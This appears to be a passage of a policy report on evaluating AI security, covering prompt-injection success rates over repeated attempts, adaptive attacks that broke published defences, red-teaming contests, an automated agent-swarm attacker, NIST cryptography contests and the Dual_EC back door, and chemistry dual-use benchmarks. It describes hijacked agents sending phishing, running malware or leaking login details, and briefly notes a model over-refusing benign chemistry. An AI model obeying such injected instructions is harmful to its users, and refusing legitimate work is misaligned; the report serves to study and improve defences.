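
When *p* is 2%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A defence that stops 98% of attacks would therefore probably fail at least once against an attacker who sends 100 emails.

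Real attempts are seldom independent. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded almost every time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula for independent attempts predicts 38% for ten, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

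The main reason is probably that some situations are much easier to exploit than others. If an attack works 4% of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest, its average success rate is 2%. A hundred attempts would then succeed at least once in only 49% of situations, compared with 87% if the attack worked 2% of the time in every situation, because repetition doesn't help in the half where the attack never works. A model may also respond to the same message in much the same way each time.

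An attacker who learns from failure succeeds more often over many attempts than a constant success rate would predict, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents attack Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 simulated scenarios. The model resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 allowed attempts in 66%. If the attackers' success rate had stayed constant, the model would have resisted all 320 in 74%. The difference is only eight scenarios, but uneven difficulty across scenarios would have pushed the result above 74%, so the attackers were probably improving.

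The formula is therefore a useful warning against relying on single-attempt scores. But it is a poor way to predict the results of repeated attempts from those scores, so an evaluator who wants to know what happens after a hundred attempts has to run them all.

### Twelve defences tested again

An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Some were meant to stop hijacking and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers who ran the new tests came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

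The team used four types of attack. Two, search and reinforcement learning, had a language model propose attacks and improve them based on their scores. A third used gradients, which are calculated inside the model and show which changes to the input would help the attack. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the team chose the type it thought most likely to succeed. It checked successful attacks by hand in case they had only fooled the automatic scoring.

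Defences that add protective wording to the prompt did badly. Two of them had held AgentDojo's standard attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but the search attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Training a model on known attacks worked no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the rate rose to 96% in these tests. Of four filters that screen for malicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

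The search attack on MELON, a defence that depends on a hidden check, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the design and 95% when the attacker did. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, and Nasr and colleagues argue that AI researchers should assume this too. A test that keeps the design secret from attackers may therefore make the defence look stronger than it is.

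These results support independent evaluation. The developers had mostly tested their defences against old attacks, or against general-purpose ones that nobody had adapted to the defence, and outsiders with a reason to break the defences reached very different conclusions. But an independent evaluator who ran the developers' attacks would have found the same low attack success rates.

*The Attacker Moves Second* shows that the original scores were misleading, but it is much less useful to a buyer choosing between a defence that fails in an hour and one that fails in a month. The team followed each defence's original test procedure, so the 71% and the 96% come from different tasks and cannot be used to rank the defences. The team also assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and did not try to establish how much effort each defence took to break. On a selected set of scenarios, the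 human participants collectively succeeded every time and the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, but hundreds of people competing for prizes are hard to compare with one program.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Public competitions have supplied much of the later evidence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which Gray Swan paid people to attack AI agents on its online platform, the Arena. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 worked. According to UK AISI, which had also worked with CAISI, researchers then ran a selection of these attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries.

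*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform. CAISI helped to analyse the contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes and drew about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and left no sign of it in its final message to the user.

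The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures average over every attempt, including weak ones. Attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) against Opus 4.5, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios with at least one success is closer to what a determined attacker would care about.

The participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn, so the contest did not cover attackers who respond to the agent's actions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the centre's own tests had found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading American ones. In some cases, attackers could get them to send phishing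 emails, run malware or hand over login details.

By autumn 2026 the older tests had become too easy for the best models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from the Arena succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But people wrote those attacks against earlier models, and replaying them is a fixed test. The low rate does not show that the same people would fail if they could adapt their attacks to the new models.

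The Google team therefore built an automated attacker from 16 AI agents, which worked in pairs, shared notes and had 20 attempts each. Each scenario gave the target model tools from two unrelated areas. In one, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the agent to record health measurements. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless in themselves, so a model could not pass just by recognising danger. The table shows how often each model resisted the weakest and strongest of the four Gemini models the team used as attackers.

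| Model under attack | Resisted Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Resisted Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Resisted Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

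An evaluator using the weakest attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. The same evaluator would have given Gemini 3.7 Flash 79% and thought it fairly robust, but the strongest attacker eventually beat it in 94 of 100 scenarios.

These numbers are for the models alone, because Google had switched off the filters and other defences that normally surround Gemini. In a smaller experiment with those defences on, a weaker attacker limited to 25 attempts hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in only six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The protected product was evidently much harder to hijack under those conditions, but the attacker, the number of attempts and the goals had also changed, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to the defences.

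### GARD: a sponsor that wanted adaptive tests

DARPA had recognised the problem with fixed attacks several years earlier, when most research concerned image classifiers. Its standard example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. When DARPA (2019) announced its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), it complained that researchers had designed existing defences for specific, predefined attacks. GARD was to produce defences against broad categories of attack, according to *GARD* (2022), a summary by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E.

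In GALE, DARPA chose a metric and had NIST apply it. For Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), DARPA instead asked researchers to propose evaluation frameworks along with theory and algorithms. It treated the test itself as an unsolved research problem, which was sensible given how often published defences had failed.

The GARD programme produced a testbed called Armory. It took attacks from an open toolbox that predated GARD, and some of its data from MITRE, a nonprofit that does government research. Users could alter the scenarios and check whether a defence gave repeatable results across a range of attacks (DARPA, 2021). GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, told MeriTalk that cryptography had improved by "letting people take a run at things," and he hoped for the same effect.

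Armory made it much easier to run many known attacks on a new defence and to repeat somebody else's test, but it could not guarantee that anyone would invent an attack for that particular defence. Once a team has built its defence to withstand every attack in the toolbox, the toolbox has become another fixed test, however large it is. DARPA also wanted tests to be both repeatable and adaptive, and these aims conflicted because an attacker who learns does something different each time.

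This was less of a handicap with images than it would be with agents. Nasr and colleagues note that simple algorithms that need little compute are far better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, so a software toolbox can do most of the work once a person has adapted it to the defence. Attacks on language models proved harder to automate, and in 2025 people were still more reliable attackers than algorithms.

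GARD has ended, but its tools are still available, and anyone can install the *Armory-library*. The programme seems to have had a weaker influence on how researchers test their defences. Six years after DARPA announced GARD, Nasr and colleagues judged that adaptive testing of defences for language models was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

### New attacks, paid attackers and effort

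The easiest fix is to write new attacks for each round of testing. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their test every quarter. CAISI added malicious tasks to AgentDojo, including mass data theft and automated phishing. These tasks exposed dangers that the original test had left out. New attacks also stop developers from training on the test.

The jump from 11% to 81% came mainly from the red teamers knowing which model they were attacking and being able to keep working until something succeeded, rather than from the novelty of their attacks. If an evaluator writes new attacks before seeing the defences, the attacker still moves first. The NIST-evaluator model would have to reverse its usual order, so that teams submit finished defences and attackers then have several weeks to study them.

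That requires a standing supply of skilled attackers. Gray Swan shows that organising one is possible. It relaunched its Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 hijacking contest that added new scenarios every week. But its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The best performer in the first Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking agents takes more technical skill. Gray Swan has had to work to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking.

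Results can depend on very few participants. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of the families each came from a single participant. If one of those four had not taken part, some models would have looked safer. Funding is another difficulty, because the sponsors of the October contest included Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, whose models such contests test. A sponsor like DARPA could pay for attackers who are independent of the developers.

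Paying by the number of successes can reward repeats of the same attack. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may contain many near-copies of the same one. The largest family in the competition contained 63 successful attacks that differed very little, and they worked in 21 scenarios. They are better evidence of one widespread weakness than of 63 separate ones.

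The most informative fix is to report how an attack's success rate changes with the number of attempts. Anthropic published such figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported. When the agent operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th, it had got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Customers can weigh these figures against how many attempts an attacker is likely to get. They couldn't do this with a single score.

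Attempts are an imperfect unit of effort, though. In the Google experiments, 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon achieved far more than 150 by a weaker model. The evaluator therefore has to specify the attacker as well as the number of attempts when drawing an effort curve, and has to draw a new curve when better attackers appear.

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. A request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026), which cites CAISI's hijacking research, mentions the principle of least privilege. Under this principle, an agent has only the access its task requires. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever instructions it reads. An evaluator can check such limits by giving an attacker control of the agent and seeing what the attacker can still do, without searching through every possible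 message. The drawback is that these limits can make agents less useful, because people want them largely to read their files, send their messages and spend their money.

### Comparing defences that face different attacks

GALE's ranking was easy to interpret because all three teams translated the same documents. If every team faces attacks designed for its own defence, a higher score may mean either a better defence or less skilled attackers.

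Dziemian and colleagues faced this problem because participants in the contest could choose their targets. They gave the models random names so that reputation would not attract attackers, and most models drew 130 to 160 attackers. They also ran a common set of 2,679 successful attacks on every model, except for attacks that needed image support, which some models lacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the open contest, but the common attacks succeeded against it less often (45%) than against Qwen3 VL (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust by either method, and 2.5% of the common attacks succeeded against it.

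A common set of attacks also tends to make strong defences look stronger than they are. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Most successful attacks are found against weak models, so a pooled set consists largely of attacks that a strong model can easily resist.

A fairer test gives every defence the same attacker and budget but lets the attacks differ. The Google table does this, and the broad order is stable. Gemini 4 Argon comes first in every column, and the three models from Chinese companies are always near the bottom. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash change places depending on the attacker, but a gap of three or four scenarios in 100 is too small to rank them. A sponsor could use results like these to choose between approaches. To set a lasting target of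 75%, as DARPA did for GALE, it would also have to specify the attacker, because Gemini 3.7 Flash would meet that target against one attacker and miss it badly against another.

The attacker might still be better suited to some defences than others. The Google team gave its agents a stock of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model, which could have put newer Gemini models at a disadvantage. Without these strategies, the strongest attacker did almost as well against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted in 35% of scenarios instead of 34%. When the attacker again started without them but could carry lessons from one scenario to the next, resistance fell to 5%. These results suggest that evaluators could make comparisons fairer by letting a strong attacker develop its own strategies against each defence from scratch, although the team tried this on only one model.

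NIST's experience with sequestered tests would help in comparing attackers and defences. Kurakin and colleagues struggled to compare their attacker with earlier ones because most researchers, worried about misuse, do not release their code. The one public attacker they could rerun succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios. A neutral laboratory could keep a collection of automated attackers private, run them on every team's finished defence and publish the effort curves. By running last year's attacker as well as the newest one, it could measure whether defences had improved and whether they had improved enough to withstand current attacks.

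## NIST's cryptography standards: public attack and a secret sponsor

NIST has much more experience with adaptive attackers than its work for DARPA and IARPA suggests. Since the 1970s, NIST and its predecessor have set standards for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. A cryptographic standard has to withstand attackers who have studied it, so NIST has run open competitions for some of its most important standards. One produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 and which is now the most widely used cipher of its type. These competitions are the strongest counterexample to the claim that NIST can't evaluate anything that has to resist an adaptive attacker.

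NIST tests candidate cryptography standards by opening them to public attack, whereas the NIST-evaluator model uses a sequestered test. Teams publish complete specifications and working code, anyone may attack them, and successful attackers publish their methods. NIST's staff also study the designs, but they rely heavily on outsiders to find the flaws. At the end of each round, NIST explains publicly which designs it is keeping and why.

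### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects internet traffic, so in December 2016 NIST asked for replacements. As Alagic, Apon and colleagues recount in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (2022), teams submitted 82 designs and NIST accepted 69. It kept 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four to become standards and sent four others into another round. Teams could make small changes between rounds, but had to publish them so that others could attack the new version.

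NIST's definition of security assumes an adaptive attacker. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under NIST's definition, the attacker can request signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies, and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. A design is only as secure as the easiest known attack allows, so the definition provides the kind of worst-case measure that agent hijacking tests need.

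Researchers broke some designs almost at once. In February 2018, Lequesne and Tillich posted an attack on the Edon-K scheme, with code, to NIST's public mailing list (*OFFICIAL COMMENT*, 2018). Edon-K's designer, Danilo Gligoroski, congratulated them, suggested that people look at other submissions instead, and withdrew the scheme. Repairs kept other designs in contention. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found two attacks on the highest security level claimed by some versions of SPHINCS+. Its team patched the first within about a month, but the patch did not stop the second. NIST still chose SPHINCS+ because the underlying design seemed sound and the attacks affected only versions that used one component.

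Rainbow got much further before it failed. It was one of three finalists for signatures when an attack cut the estimated computation needed to break it by 20 to 55 bits. Each bit is a factor of two, so even a 20-bit cut reduced the computation by a factor of about a million. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens then recovered secret keys for one of the proposed sizes in 53 hours on average. NIST dropped Rainbow in July 2022.

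In the same month, NIST advanced SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, to the fourth round. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers later broke it completely in an hour on a laptop, even though it had survived three rounds. Surviving years of public attack is therefore good evidence of security but far from proof, because a scheme may survive only until the right people try the right idea.

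### HAWK and a new kind of attacker

NIST opened a second contest in 2022 because it wanted more kinds of signature. It received 50 submissions, accepted 40 in 2023 and kept 14 in October 2024 (PKI Consortium, *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes*, 2025). In December 2025, Liu wrote to the mailing list on NIST's behalf to encourage more attacks (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). NIST then kept nine designs, including HAWK (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

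HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and the secret key removes the disguise. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in their paper *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the grid could search for the key in a lattice of at most half the size. They did not know of such a symmetry, so their result did not break HAWK. In its report on the second round, NIST still asked for more analysis of the mathematical problem behind the scheme.

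Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a symmetry that worked. Anthropic says a group of AI agents read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to exploit it. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

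*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, estimates that the attack reduces the number of basic operations needed to recover a key from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, the two sizes meant for real use. The reduction for HAWK-512 is a factor of 2^42, or about four trillion, but 2^108 operations is still far beyond any computer. Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The exponents fell by less than that, 28% and 37%, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its old security.

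Anthropic could run the whole attack only on HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a target for attackers. Recovering a key takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The program then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with NIST's reference code.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its result in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming the result. The Hacker News (2026) reported that doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but made it uncompetitive.

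The contest handled this well because its rules already allowed any attack from anyone. NIST did not need to foresee AI attackers, approve Anthropic's method or design a new test. A fixed set of attacks assembled in 2024 would have missed this one. Someone else might soon have broken HAWK anyway. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), at a company that sells quantum-security services, reports that another researcher on the mailing list disclosed a weaker attack, developed with GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July.

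### Why public attack is harder with frontier models

Four conditions made these contests work, and frontier models meet them unevenly.

The object under attack has to be public and fixed. HAWK's attackers had its full specification, and van Gent and Pulles's work was still useful a year later because HAWK still relied on the same problem. Most leading American developers keep their models' weights secret and can change a model, or the filters around it, at any time, so an attack on one version may fail on the next. Models with published weights meet this condition, but the most capable models are seldom among them. A developer could come closer by keeping one version available to outside attackers for a set period, but the period would have to be short. NIST took more than five years from its call for post-quantum designs to its first choices, and no model stays at the frontier for that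 long.

Other people also have to be able to check a break. They can check a forged signature by running NIST's code on it. Some attacks on AI systems are just as easy to confirm, such as when a hijacked agent sends a private file to a stranger. It is much harder to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, and harder still to prove that a model has a hidden objective.

Cryptographers also have this difficulty when nobody can run the attack. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack requires the encrypted versions of about 2^105 chosen messages, so Anthropic could test only its parts and a miniature version. The model produced the idea within about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was right. According to Qtonic, people on NIST's mailing list responded to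 the HAWK result by asking that future AI-generated attacks come with machine-checkable proofs or demonstrations on smaller targets.

Breaking a smaller target is convincing in cryptography because the mathematics connects it to the larger ones. Straznickas and Weis proved that their method works for every HAWK size that is a power of two, from four upwards, so breaking HAWK-256 tested an argument that also covers HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. Nobody has a comparable theorem for neural networks, and TrojAI's experience with weight analysis suggests that success on a small model is much weaker evidence about a frontier model.

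Attackers must also gain more by publishing than by keeping quiet. An academic who breaks a famous scheme earns a reputation, and Anthropic got to show what its model could do. Someone who finds a reliable way to hijack an AI agent can use or sell the method instead of publishing it. A well-meaning researcher also has a reason to keep quiet, because publishing the attack could help criminals while people are still using the agent. Prizes such as Gray Swan's improve the incentives, but the organisers must still decide how much of the winning attacks to release.

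Finally, it has to be easy to drop a broken design. Nobody depended on HAWK, and NIST had eight other candidates as well as the three post-quantum standards it had published in August 2024. Outsiders often get to attack a frontier model only after its release, when withdrawing it would cost the developer money and disrupt its customers. Once the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them at all. A more basic problem is that a contest that dropped every broken model would have none left. In the Google experiments, the strongest attacker hijacked every model in at least a third of the scenarios.

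Cryptography also loses this advantage once a standard is in use. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, who reviewed NIST's work in 2014, noted that the keys of AES's predecessor, DES, were obviously too short by the 1980s. NIST did not withdraw its support for DES until 2004.

A public contest would suit safeguards better than whole models. Teams could submit defences against hijacking, built around a model with published weights, before any customer relied on them. The rules could define the forbidden actions precisely enough for a computer to check whether an attack had worked. Nasr and colleagues ran their attacks only after the defences were published. NIST could require such attacks before recommending a defence, and rank entries by the effort needed to break them instead of dropping all those that failed. The contest would not find hidden objectives or measure dangerous knowledge.

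### Dual_EC_DRBG: a warning that NIST did not act on

Publishing a design for others to attack helps only if NIST acts on what they find. NIST failed to do so with Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that generates random-looking numbers. Computers make secret keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can break most of the encryption that relies on them.

Dual_EC came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and also intercepts foreign ones. NIST and the NSA worked on the algorithm together, first in a committee that sets standards for the financial industry and then in writing NIST's own guideline, SP 800-90. NIST published the guideline in 2006 with Dual_EC as one of four recommended algorithms. The NSA had much of a sponsor's influence, although it was not funding competing teams as DARPA does. It supplied the design, had its own uses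 for it and urged NIST to keep it.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The rules of the curve make it possible to add points together, so multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. With large numbers, working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. At each step, the generator takes a secret number *s*, outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *s* × Q, and derives its next secret number from *s* × P. Suppose that whoever chose the points started with a number *d*, made P equal to *d* × Q, and kept *d*. Then:

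*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

The output almost reveals *s* × Q. Someone who knows *d* can guess the few missing digits, multiply the result by *d* and obtain *s* × P, which gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. The points look randomly chosen to everyone else.

Members of the financial committee knew about this possibility by 2005. A patent application from January of that year described an "escrow key" and a way to choose the points that would prevent one. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog (2014) that two public studies in early 2006 found a different flaw, a slight statistical bias in the output. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the possible back door at a leading cryptography conference. After the security writer Bruce Schneier raised it in *Wired*, NIST replied that it had no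 evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

NIST let users generate their own points, but the guideline recommended the NSA's, and products had to include those to pass NIST's validation programme. More than 50 validated products implemented the algorithm, and some versions of BSAFE, a software library from the company RSA, used it by default.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. One of its stated goals was to "influence policies, standards" for such technology. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC. By October 2014, it was listing the removal of Dual_EC from the draft revised guideline as one of its reforms (NIST, 2014).

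### What reviewers could establish

NIST asked its main outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The committee recruited seven experts and published their separate assessments with its own recommendations in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

The assessments show fairly clearly that NIST was wrong to accept the NSA's points, because it knew that whoever chose the points could have a back door. In October 2004, NIST staff had asked a contractor where the points came from and learned that the NSA had told people not to talk about it. The NSA later told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff, so it deferred to the NSA, which did.

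The claim that the NSA deliberately planted a back door and kept the key is an inference. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, thought it "highly likely". Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by NIST or the NSA to undermine the algorithm, and said he knew of no confirmation of the Snowden allegations. Preneel called the points "likely compromised" but couldn't tell whether NIST had been negligent or complicit. Felten believed NIST had acted in good faith.

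Felten's view of the NSA is the most plausible. Discarding more of each output would have removed the bias and made the back door impractical, yet the NSA argued that no fix was needed. It defended its points by saying that it had to protect existing investments. As Preneel observed, this was a weak argument, because two computers don't need to generate random numbers in the same way to communicate. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and only the secret number could prove that someone had it. Shumow and Ferguson's warning was therefore harder to settle than the attack on HAWK, where anyone could check the recovered key.

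The panel had only a few weeks for its review and relied largely on NIST's account of events. Preneel had not seen the internal documents, and the NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the panel could read it. No one from the NSA attended the main meeting.

NIST staff told the panel that they had asked whether the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to recommend an algorithm that could have one. They could have answered the second question without guessing the NSA's intentions. Felten suggested that NIST could have guarded against a back door by choosing new points at random in a public ceremony, or by adding a final step to the algorithm that made the back door useless.

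Cutting the NSA out entirely would also have meant losing some good advice. In the 1970s the agency changed part of DES's design without explaining why, and many people suspected sabotage. Cryptographers outside the agency later discovered a powerful type of attack and realised that the change had protected DES against it. But the NSA had also pushed for DES's shorter key, which weakened the cipher. Outsiders could not tell at the time which piece of advice was good.

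### What NIST changed

US law required NIST to consult the NSA on these standards. The Visiting Committee did not object to NIST taking the NSA's advice, but recommended that NIST be able to assess that advice independently and reject it. It also recommended that NIST hire more experts, use open competitions where appropriate, and seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it got in the way of good standards.

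Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who had worked on the guideline, set out the agency's reforms in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015). NIST would list NSA co-authors as authors, whereas it had previously mentioned some only in the acknowledgements. It would consider NSA algorithms only after public review, publish the comments it received on drafts and answer each one publicly. It would also keep better records, because it had struggled to reconstruct its decisions about Dual_EC. NIST finalized the revised procedures in March 2016.

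Kelsey doubted that new procedures would be enough. He thought preventing another Dual_EC depended more on NIST having its own experts, a different relationship with the NSA, and staff who expected serious attackers to target the standards process itself.

These reforms are hard to apply to frontier AI testing, in which the NSA also has a role, because outsiders can't check a classified test the way they can check NIST's judgement through public comments and open competitions. NIST could still apply the lesson about the points by making sure that no single agency supplies the test, interprets the results and decides what outsiders may see. For classified work, it could ask experts who have security clearances but don't work for the agency that designed the test to repeat part of it and publish whether they agree.

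## DualChem and other tests of dangerous knowledge

NIST's cryptography contests work because anyone can read a design and publish an attack on it. Evaluators can't be as open when they test whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon, since a good set of questions and answers might also help that person. CAISI's partnership with the company Scale AI has produced one such test, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, which Scale announced on 28 October 2026.

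*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the test as the first result of a research agreement that Scale and CAISI signed in February 2025. DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, covering areas such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts wrote the questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered around 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best models reached about 67%.

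In GALE, NIST prepared the test and did the scoring. For DualChem, the government chose chemistry and its experts helped decide what the questions should cover, but Scale developed the questions, tested the models and announced the results. Scale sells evaluations to companies and governments, so it gains if officials conclude that they need more tests like this one. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cared about. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. None of this makes the scores wrong, but NIST had no comparable interest in GALE's results, and outsiders can't check Scale's work against the questions because Scale has withheld them.

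### Why the questions are ambiguous

Many safety tests use plainly harmful requests. A model can do well on them by refusing anything that mentions a well-known poison, and a person with bad intentions can leave out the name. DualChem's questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could serve a good purpose or a bad one. They could come from a graduate student with a failed experiment or from someone trying to make a weapon. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process that could produce a useful material or a harmful one.

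Ambiguous questions can also expose the opposite fault, refusing people who have good reasons to ask. *Forbidden Science* (2025), an open set of dual-use questions, grew partly out of frustration that an Anthropic model would not discuss chemical methods for recycling plastic.

Scale found that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. The models' danger ratings for the questions also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

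Flagging a question and then answering it is less worrying than it sounds, because DualChem's questions all have plausible legitimate uses. A model that refused whenever it noticed a risk would let down the graduate student every time. The weak agreement with experts is more worrying, because a model can't weigh risk against benefit if it misjudges the risk. But even an expert would struggle to judge the risk from a single question, since much of the danger depends on who is asking and what else they have asked. A developer can check a customer's identity or review a series of conversations, but a test made of single questions doesn't measure those safeguards.

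*CyberDualEval* (2026) found a similar weakness in computer security, using a finer measure. Each of its 430 tasks is based on software vulnerabilities and has three phases: analysing the flaw, writing code to demonstrate it, and writing an exploit that an attacker could use. For each answer, the researchers estimated how much of the remaining work towards misuse the model had done for the user. They concluded that current models don't distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. Part of the test automatically checks whether answers work by running the code. An evaluator would need a laboratory to do the same for chemistry, and nobody should run the experiments for the most dangerous questions.

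### What a score of 67% means

In GALE a higher score was always better, but a score of 67% on DualChem is good for a chemist who wants help and bad for an official worried about chemical weapons. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because a model can fail either by not knowing the correct answer or by refusing to give it. DARPA could tell its translation teams to reach 75%, but CAISI has no obvious target to set for DualChem. The assumption that a sponsor can express its aim as an open metric therefore fails here, even apart from secrecy.

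Scale came closer to what an official needs by testing people too. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry answered about 32% of the dual-use tasks correctly without a language model and about 48% with one. The difference is the model's uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The difference is 16 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5 between the participants' scores and the baseline. Ratios look more dramatic when people start from a low level. For example, going from 5% to 20% is a fourfold improvement but adds only 15 points.

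Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale wanted to know how much help a novice could get, but the participants had chemistry degrees, so they were not novices in the usual sense. With a model's help they scored slightly below the average model working alone, so they may not have used the models as well as they could have. They were also only answering questions, so the study did not test whether the same help would get someone through a real procedure. The evidence from biology on that point is mixed.

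### WMDP: harmless questions about nearby knowledge

One way around the secrecy problem is to avoid dangerous questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale led the creation of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as the background science a person would need first. The writers removed questions they considered too sensitive and published the rest.

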